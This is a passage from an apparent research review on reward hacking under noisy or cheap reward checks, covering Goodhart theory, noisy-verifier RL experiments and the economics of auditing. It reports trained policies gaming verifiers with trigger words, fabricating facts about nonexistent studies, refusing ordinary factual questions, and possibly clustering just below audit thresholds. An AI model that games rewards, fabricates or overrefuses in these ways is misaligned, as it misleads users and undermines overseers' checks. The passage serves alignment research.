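*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee for averaging several reward models, but only when their errors are unbiased. It notes that models fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking,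 because some errors appeared in every member.

Diversity among judges helps only up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six frontier judges, the panel's effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In Kohli's study, the nine-model panel barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% to 71.8%) and clearly lost on another (77.7% to 84.2%).

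Even fresh noise may do less damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling, because independent errors tend to cancel over many updates. Experiments with corrupted rewards can test this.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If independent noise enters the score, the true goal may or may not keep rising, depending on how often the noise takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Normally distributed noise is light-tailed.

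Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to stop the policy moving too far from where it started. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the initial policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, so that it scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers has an average score more than 10 points higher, at a divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that scores above a million in one answer out of 100,000 also gains more than 10 points on average, at a divergence of about 0.0003. If the initial policy's scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, the first change would require a divergence of about 5,000.

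The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with such a small divergence gains almost none of it on average. The proof assumes that the reward has a finite mean under the initial policy and depends only on the finished text. The error need not be independent of the true value. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that the outcome depends on training dynamics.

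Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result under stronger assumptions. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the optimal policy without limit. Regressional loss slows this increase but never reverses it.

True values often have an upper limit, since an answer can't be better than fully correct. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens to best-of-n sampling in that case.

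| Error in the score | True value of the chosen answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Eventually returns to the average of a random pick |
| Normal, but largest for poor answers | Can end below a random pick |

The return to average may appear only when selecting from a very large number of answers. Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 answers using Student's t-distribution, whose tails become lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value rose and then fell at every level of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 answers, although in theory it must eventually fall. A developer who stopped at 512 could not tell this case from harmless, normally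 distributed noise.

A high correlation between score and true value offers little protection when the error has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, score and true value can be negatively correlated among the best-scoring answers. As a rough guide, they advise against selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all answers. Even with ρ = 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%, which is about as selective as taking the best of seven.

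Limiting the size of rewards prevents the failure under a KL penalty but does not help best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so mapping them to a fixed range without changing their order does not change which sample is chosen.

### The tails of real reward models

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reward models have light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but harder to classify on 30,000 strings of random tokens. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found none that would raise a policy's average reward much for the divergence required. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny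 part of the possible texts, and the paper measured the tails of the reward, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of its error.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model then rose and collapsed. Training was much more stable under a Rényi divergence penalty, which is harsher on large increases in the probability of any one output. The transformation did not change how the proxy ranked any two answers, so judges' agreement about rankings would have been the same before and after, although the results of training were very different.

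Gui and colleagues looked for failures directly by testing 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average, and all six involved programming. With one reward model, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. Label noise does not explain this pattern, because all five tasks had answers that a program could mark as right or wrong. The reward model's accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones predicted the failures nearly as well as a measure designed for the top scores.

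### Noise that depends on quality

Light tails do not guarantee steady improvement if judges are noisier about some answers than others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Judges' errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 for answers with true values between −1 and 1, and judges make no errors on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality.

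Now consider an answer that scores above 10. A true value that high occurs about once in 10²³ answers, while an error above 9 on a middling answer occurs about three times in a million. Nearly all such scores therefore belong to middling answers. As the required score rises, the expected true value approaches 1 and stops improving. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among middling answers those near 1 need the least luck to get a high score.)

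The results are worse when the noise is greatest for bad answers. Gui and colleagues simulated six such cases with normally distributed noise. In four of them, the true value eventually fell as n grew, and in the worst case it ended below that of a random pick. In one of those four, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

The noise in these examples can be completely independent from one judge to the next, so it is label noise in the strict sense, yet it can cause a plateau or a fall instead of a steady regressional loss. This is a serious problem for the proposed link. Developers can't detect it from an average agreement coefficient, which does not show which answers the judges disagree about. They would need to measure disagreement separately for good, middling and bad answers, which again requires some trusted labels.

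Dependence between error and quality may also explain why the gold score fell in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the errors probably weren't independent of quality, because reward models seem to have light tails and light-tailed, independent errors can't cause such a fall. Optimizing for these errors may have favoured features that made the answers worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also acknowledges that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

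### Disagreement without a single truth

So far, we have assumed that each answer has one true value, which judges perceive with some error. That is not always reasonable, because judges can disagree without either making an error. For example, a screening test might prevent a few deaths but lead to many unnecessary biopsies. Two doctors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to recommend it, because they weigh the harms and benefits differently.

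An agreement coefficient treats this disagreement as noise. If each doctor's score is a common part plus a personal part, the formula is the same whether the personal part is a mistake or a conviction. Asking the same doctor again later can help separate the two, because random errors vary between occasions and convictions usually don't. The small effect of doctor identity in HealthBench doesn't rule out differences in values, because it measures how strict each doctor is overall, and a difference in values may affect only certain cases.

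Kohli cites earlier research which found that people's disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another are systematic, not just noise. Kohli warns that even with 100 annotators, the majority label on a contested item may reflect only the most common preference.

The effect on the forecast depends on what the developer wants. If the goal is the average approval of some population, that average is X, and each judge's difference from it acts as sampling noise. More judges will then give a better estimate of X, and the regressional formula can apply.

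If the goal is to give each user good advice, the average rating can be the wrong target. Suppose that 60% of users rate a blunt style +1 and 40% rate it −1. The average is +0.2, so training will make the model blunter, and the 40% will like its answers less and less. More labels would only confirm the 60–40 split, and discounting the score for noise would not help because the ratings contain no noise. The developer has to decide whose preferences should count, or let the model answer different users differently.

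## What training on noisy rewards shows

Several teams have deliberately corrupted rewards to measure how much random errors harm reinforcement learning, where these errors can cancel out over many updates.

Most of these studies used arithmetic or coding tasks, where a program can check every answer. They trained models on rewards that were wrong at a known rate, then measured accuracy with the exact verifier.

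### Learning, drift and collapse

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combined the two error rates into one number:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts answers at random. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

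Their model describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how much more or less probable the answer becomes. On average, correct answers have an advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of the model gives

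dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, the policy drifts, and if J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarize the case where J is above 0 as "rate, not fate", because noise slows learning without changing where it ends.

They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. This is about right early on, but the ratio grows as mistakes get rarer. Suppose a verifier misjudges 25% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, and half of the policy's answers are wrong at the start. According to the formula, getting down to 10% wrong takes 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, getting down to 1% takes about 5 times as many, and getting down to 0.1% takes about 14 times as many.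 The ratio grows because a perfect verifier's rewards become almost uniform when mistakes are rare, so dividing by a small σ amplifies the few differences that remain, while the noisy verifier's false negatives keep σ large.

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They used no KL penalty and stopped after 1,410 steps. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

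| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the model predicts. The verifier with J = 0.7 produced 73% of the perfect verifier's gain, and the two with J = 0.3 produced 40% and 23%. If the model is right, longer training would close these gaps, even though the fractions look like regressional slopes. The experiment ended too early to show whether it would, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

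The two verifiers with J = 0.3 give different results because their values of σ differ. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives, so the formula predicts that the model will learn 2.3 times as fast with the first. Rad and colleagues connect the result to the model's rates late in training, but those rates favour the verifier that makes only false positives.

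### Why random flips do not inflate the score

If errors are random, a policy with accuracy a receives an average reward of

false positive rate + J × a.

When accuracy rises by 10 points, the average reward therefore rises by only 10J points. With J = 0.7, the developer would see a true gain of 5.8 points as a gain of about 4.1. In regressional loss, the score instead rises by more than the true goal.

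The methods differ because best-of-n selects one particular answer, including any lucky error in its score. Reinforcement learning makes a kind of answer more probable, but new answers of that kind get new errors, so the policy cannot learn to produce lucky ones.

Random noise can still lower final accuracy if the developer uses a KL penalty. Training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty, and noise weakens the reward's pull. Suppose the initial policy is wrong half the time and the coefficient on the reward's pull is ten times the coefficient on the penalty. In the model by Rad and colleagues, the final policy is wrong about 7% of the time with a perfect verifier and about 18% of the time with one that misjudges a quarter of all answers. Weakening the penalty would lower the error rate, but more training would not.

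### Flipping one answer or the whole group

The damage also depends on how the errors are arranged. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and flipped some of the test results. When they flipped the results for a whole group of answers at once, Qwen3 8B lost less than one point at flip rates up to 20% and two points at 30%. The confidence intervals include larger losses, up to 2.9 points at a flip rate of 20%.

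In other conditions, they flipped either every test result for some answers or individual test results. A flip rate of 10% lowered the best scores of two models by 3.0 to 4.6 points, though each setting had only one or two noisy runs.

Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage in it. Flipping a share q of groups this way multiplies the average update by (1 − 2q), so at 20% the update points the same way but is 60% as large as it would be with clean rewards. Flipping the rewards of single answers also changes how the answers in a group rank, which makes each update less reliable.

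The whole-group errors were perfectly correlated within a group but did little harm, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. A verifier that always misjudged certain answers would repeat the same errors, and the policy could learn from them.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random flips with systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the answer, such as a word or its formatting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then tested each model on 500 new sums. The table shows pass@1, the percentage of attempts that were correct.

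| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
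| Rejects correct answers that lack the mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct value | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of these errors as a delay, which fits Qwen better than OLMo. When half of its correct answers were rejected, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run, and 500 steps of training were too few to show whether it would have caught up.

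Systematic false negatives also mostly caused delays, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both models then got better at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50. With nearly all rewards the same, the models had little left to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. The "Certainly" models opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. The "python" models wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, one gave about −33 instead of 79.637. The same patterns appeared across three random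 seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

The "python" result also shows that a positive J does not guarantee learning. That verifier accepted every correct answer, so its J was 1 minus its false positive rate and could never be negative. Accuracy still fell from about 20% to below 1%. Rad and colleagues' formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Here, the verifier gave wrong answers containing "python" the same reward as correct answers, and gave other wrong answers nothing.

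### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

To find out why "Certainly" and "python" led to such different results, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models. For each one, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular three-word phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the initial policy's answers and measured each phrase's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage of the answers containing the phrase, calculated with the exact verifier. If it is positive, answers with the phrase tend to be better than the others in their group. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

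| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers. Once they were common, wrong answers earned rewards too, and learning stopped early. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the rare ones tended to disappear as the model learned to answer correctly. The common ones earned enough reward to dominate the output, and the "reason step by" model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum.

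Gupta and Joshi write that the loss follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. That product doesn't rank these four runs correctly, since the best and worst results both have negative products. Frequency seems to matter mainly when the conditional advantage is negative.

None of the four phrases appeared in more than 13% of the initial answers, so the verifier's false positive rate started low. OLMo scored only 6 points lower when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model to guess too high or too low.

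The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that accepted that word did no harm. But the model could already get close to the right answer, and when the verifier accepted near misses, its accuracy collapsed at most of the tolerances tested. A developer who inspected only the task and the verifier could not have predicted either result.

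Adding randomness to an exploitable error can make it less harmful. When wrong answers containing "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the error. These answers earned 0.5 on average, while correct answers earned 1. When wrong answers with the word earned a reward 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps.

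### Exceptions in other studies

Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that random errors mostly slow learning has important exceptions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy, which seems to contradict that conclusion. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in that paper's experiments. They point out that these runs had a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty, either of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. The runs also lacked clipping, which limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

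The effect of noise also depends on the model. According to the review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was 0.4, which predicts slower learning rather than collapse. The earlier experiment on authorization policies is another exception, because random noise of 15% on each feature left that model worse than it began.

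Some models have also improved when the theory predicts drift. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. The Qwen model may have seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This uncertainty is a problem for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

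Wrong reference answers produced something closer to a mild, steady loss. Zhu and Kang replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers. The average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors were systematic, so the gradual loss that the hypothesis predicts for random noise can also come from non-random errors.

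### Noisy scores in best-of-n

The regressional formula should work better for best-of-n, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with a simulated robot. At each decision, a policy used camera images and an instruction to propose up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted what each would do, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted score for progress and safety. In one condition, the team added independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects.

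Across 60 task settings, the robot finished 43.8% of episodes safely when it had only one proposal. With 75 proposals, this rose to 49.8% with a perfect simulator but only 44.5% with noisy positions, so the noise removed almost 90% of the benefit. The chosen movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 and an average true score of 0.020. This combination of a large apparent gain and little real improvement is typical of severe regressional loss.

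On some tasks, more proposals made the results worse. When the robot had to hand over a soda can, it succeeded in 50% of episodes with 5 proposals and 10% with 75. Each percentage comes from only ten episodes, and Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results. Even without that selection, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. A group of five obstacle-avoidance tasks provides slightly stronger evidence. As proposals increased from 30 to 75, the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. In other groups, performance fell and then recovered.

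A reversal would not contradict the formula, because its assumptions do not hold here. The noise added to the positions was normal and independent, but the score depended on whether the robot had touched an obstacle or grasped an object. A small error in position can change either result, so the error in the score may depend on how good the movement really is. In a separate analysis of 40 of the settings, the team considered only movements that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe. The number of selected movements that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75.

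### Noise in preference labels

Developers who train a reward model on human comparisons face a different problem, because the model can turn random mistakes into fixed errors. Coste and colleagues found that overoptimization occurred with or without 25% label noise. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for methods that learn from human feedback, trained reward models on labels from simulated annotators and used them for best-of-n sampling. In this setup, however, label noise accounted for most of the overoptimization. Of the four flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that caused it.

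This is evidence against the proposed link. If noise caused only regressional loss, a higher flip rate would flatten the curve without making it turn downward. In the terms of the gold reward model experiment, noise would lower α and leave β unchanged. In *AlpacaFarm*, however, noise seems to have created the kind of downturn that β represents.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compares a reward function trained on a simulated user's noisy choices with one trained on correct choices. The noisy one was closer to the true reward on the data used to train the reward functions, but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced. Collecting more noisy comparisons seemed to make the results worse. Label noise led to an extremal failure here, and a test on the original data would have favoured the wrong reward function.

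Later work has found more tolerance of label noise, but with different measures. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that 25% random noise lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%. Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show what happens once a policy optimizes the score, and *AlpacaFarm* found overoptimization at the same flip rate.

Aouad and colleagues did measure gold reward, and their scaling rule held with 33.6% of labels changed. However, the rule has a free intercept and slope, so noise could lower every peak without worsening the fit. Their noise was also milder than uniform flipping. They made a label more likely to be wrong when the two answers had similar gold rewards, so most mistakes were on pairs where the choice mattered little. Uniform flipping at a 25% rate mislabels pairs with an obvious winner as often as close pairs.

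Human errors probably fall in between. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models memorize some of the resulting mistakes. If the mistakes cluster around certain kinds of prompts, collecting more labels of the same kind may not average them out.

### Which results count as regressional loss

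Slower learning can look like regressional loss if training stops early. The difference is that more training closes the gap, and that the score does not overstate the gain. By these standards, only some of the results support the link:

| Source of noise | Typical result | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| New random errors at each step of reinforcement learning | Accuracy rises more slowly | Delay |
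| New random errors combined with a KL penalty | Accuracy settles at a lower level | Lasting loss, without an inflated score |
| Noisy scores in best-of-n | The score rises much more than real performance | Regressional loss, with possible reversals |
| Flipped labels used to train a reward model | Quality may peak and then fall | Extremal loss in some cases |
| False positives that the policy can learn to trigger | Accuracy stalls or collapses | Exploitation |

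Label noise therefore predicts regressional loss when a developer selects answers directly by noisy scores. It is a weak predictor for reward models trained on noisy labels, and it predicts the wrong kind of loss for reinforcement learning with new random errors.

In that last case, disagreement between judges can still be used to estimate J. Suppose two judges work independently, and each misjudges the same share q of good answers and of bad ones. They disagree on a share D = 2q(1 − q) of answers, and J is 1 − 2q, so J = √(1 − 2D). The physicians in HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which would make J about 0.74. If a different physician graded each answer during training, a policy that was right half the time would at first learn about three quarters as fast as with perfect grading. This estimate treats every disagreement as a random mistake and leaves out any error that physicians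 share or that a policy could learn to trigger.

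## Why costly checking should invite exploitation

False positives that a policy could learn to trigger did far more damage in those experiments than random errors, but researchers had built most of them into the verifiers by hand. According to the hypothesis, expensive checking creates such errors on real tasks. The argument has four premises:

- When a full check is expensive, developers ration it or replace it with a cheaper one.
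- The cheaper check makes errors that depend on visible features of the output, such as its tone or format.
- The policy can find those features during training.
- Producing them earns more reward than doing the task.

All four conditions must hold. If the last one fails, for example, the policy can cheat but gains nothing by doing so.

### How a cheap check becomes exploitable

Developers do replace expensive checks with cheaper ones, as with the model judge for patient summaries. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of doing this on programming problems. Its cheap check ran either the problem's tests or a test function that the model had written. After 80 training steps with no other check, 24.2% of the model's answers passed the cheap check but failed the real tests. This supports the premise that policies find errors in cheap checks. It provides little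 evidence about cost, because running the real tests on a short program is cheap, and the team made them scarce by imposing a budget.

The features a policy exploits depend on the particular check. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both reward models were right on 79.8% of held-out comparisons, and neither could tell true answers from false ones. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of test questions. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Because the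 task was the same, a developer could not have used its checking cost to predict which of these opposite habits would appear.

A blind spot did not always lead to exploitation. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not an answer repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, although the trusted score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that did. Training did not make the policies more likely to repeat such mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases behavior to which the reward model gives extra reward, while flaws that it only fails to penalize persist without growing.

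Expensive checking also leaves developers with fewer labels, which did harm here, as in the gold reward model experiment. When the team chose the best of 64 answers, 42% of the score gain did not reflect real quality for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000.

### When exploitation pays

A simple inspection model shows when cheating earns more than honest work. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a failed attempt earns 0. A policy that does the task honestly succeeds with probability q, so it earns q on average. It could instead produce a bad output that always passes the cheap check. The developer gives each output a full audit with probability p, and a bad output that fails the audit costs the policy F. Cheating therefore earns (1 − p) − pF on average, which is more than q when

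p < (1 − q) / (1 + F).

If the developer can spend B per output on audits and each audit costs c, it can audit a fraction p = B/c of outputs. For several cases, the table shows the threshold for p and, with a budget of $1 per output, the most an audit can cost before cheating becomes worthwhile.

| Honest success rate (q) | Penalty (F) | Cheating pays if the audit rate is below | Cheating pays if an audit costs more than |
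|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | $1.43 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 14% | $7.14 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% | $2.50 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 8% | $12.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | $10 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2% | $50 |

With a penalty of 4 and audits at $10 each, the budget covers enough audits to deter a policy that succeeds at the task 60% of the time, but not one that succeeds 30% of the time. Checking cost therefore predicts exploitation only in combination with task difficulty, the penalty and the budget. Timing may matter too. A policy gets better at the task as it trains, which lowers the audit rate needed to deter cheating, but a policy that learns to cheat early may never get enough practice at the task to improve.

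The model assumes that cheating passes the routine check and honest failures do not. If honest failures passed too, an honest policy would earn q + (1 − q)(1 − p(1 + F)), which is never less than a cheating policy earns. Cheating would then be the better policy only if honest work had some further disadvantage. This fits the result for mistaken suggestions, where the reward models failed to detect some bad answers but gave them no extra reward.

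The programming experiment provides a rough test of the formula. Li and colleagues audited 33% of the answers that passed the initial check, and the penalty for a caught answer equaled the reward for an accepted one, so F was 1. Cheating should therefore earn more reward on average than honest attempts unless the policy solves more than 34% of problems honestly. When the team chose individual answers to audit at random, 46–56% of all answers still exploited the initial check late in training.

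They got a much better result by choosing the audits differently. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the team started with the problems where the fewest had passed. Exploitation fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many full checks. The reason lies in how GRPO compares answers to the same problem. If k of K answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of

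√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

With 16 answers, that is 3.75 for an answer that passes alone and 0.25 when 15 pass. A trick that works on a hard problem gets the largest reward, so catching it there changes the policy most. Without a penalty, when a caught answer earned the same as a failed attempt (F = 0), auditing hard problems first was no better than auditing problems at random.

Random audits can work in other settings. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace digits according to given rules but could earn the same reward by copying a partly wrong hint. Without audits, its reward rose while it gave fewer correct answers. Auditing accepted answers reduced the copying, even when only 25% of them were audited. No single audit rate appears to be safe for every task.

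### What the economics of crime adds

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of spending the time on something else. Catching offenders is expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save on police by halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment, without causing more crime. In theory, it can continue until it catches almost nobody and imposes enormous fines on the few it does catch.

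If training worked this way, checking cost would hardly matter. A developer who can spend $1 per output on auditing, when each audit costs $1,000, could check one output in a thousand. By the formula, a penalty of 700 would be enough to deter a policy that succeeds honestly 30% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the audit rate and adjusting the penalty rate so that their product stayed at 1. They then used two language models as judges to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat the initial policy's.

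| Audit rate | Penalty rate | Answers that beat the initial policy's |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, severe audits halved the share of the score gain that lacked real quality, but the answers were hardly better than with no audits. People also seem to respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size, which Becker explains by supposing that offenders like risk. For the policy, a likelier cause is that a few heavily penalized answers dominated each update and made training erratic. More audits also give the policy more trusted scores, which could account for some of the benefit. The team tested audits without fines only at the 5% rate, where the audits raised the win rate to 68.0%.

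Adding a second easy check did not work as well as auditing. When the policy's reward was the lower of the scores from two reward models of different families, its win rate fell to 61.4%.

The economics of lending suggests which outputs to audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who can see a firm's income only by paying for an inspection. If inspections follow a fixed rule, the best contract is ordinary debt, where the firm pays a fixed sum and the investor inspects only when the firm claims it can't pay. Firms gain by understating their income, so the investor has no reason to inspect the ones that pay in full.

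A policy is rewarded for appearing to succeed, so the developer should audit only accepted outputs. If the cheap check rejects half of all outputs, this doubles the audit rate for accepted outputs at no extra cost. Townsend also shows that inspecting a random selection of low reports can be better than inspecting all of them, because the threat of inspection keeps firms honest and fewer inspections save money. But a firm knows the terms of its contract in advance, whereas a penalty affects a policy in training only when it is applied, which is another reason not to make audits too rare.

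### Unpredictable full checks and predictable partial checks

Suppose a developer has the capacity for only a tenth of the checking needed to examine every output in full. The developer could fully examine a random tenth of the outputs. Every bad output would then have a 10% chance of failing an audit, and a large enough penalty could make cheating unprofitable.

The developer could instead examine the same tenth of every output, such as the first page of each report. This costs the same, but a policy can learn to be careful only on the first page. For an error on page two, p is zero, so no penalty can deter it. Low-cost checks usually have this weakness because they cover the same features every time. The hypothesis is therefore stronger when developers respond to high costs by shortening every check than when they respond by checking fewer outputs.

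There is only slight evidence so far that policies learn to narrowly avoid predictable audits. Wang and colleagues audited an answer whenever one reward model's score exceeded another's by more than a fixed amount. They then looked for a cluster of answers just below that threshold, as economists do to detect people keeping their income just below a tax limit. They found 3.7% more answers in that range than expected, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, but the interval for the difference included zero. The share of answers that triggered an audit also rose from 5% to 8.2%, so the policy was not avoiding audits on any large scale.

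A fixed audit rule can work well if a policy can't easily avoid it. Li and colleagues started with the problems where few answers had passed, so an answer's chance of being audited depended on how the other answers to that problem had done, which no single answer could affect.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may examine every output but see only part of what the model did. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to install software may read the final log but not the thousands of lines behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) develops a theory of what a policy learns from such judgments.

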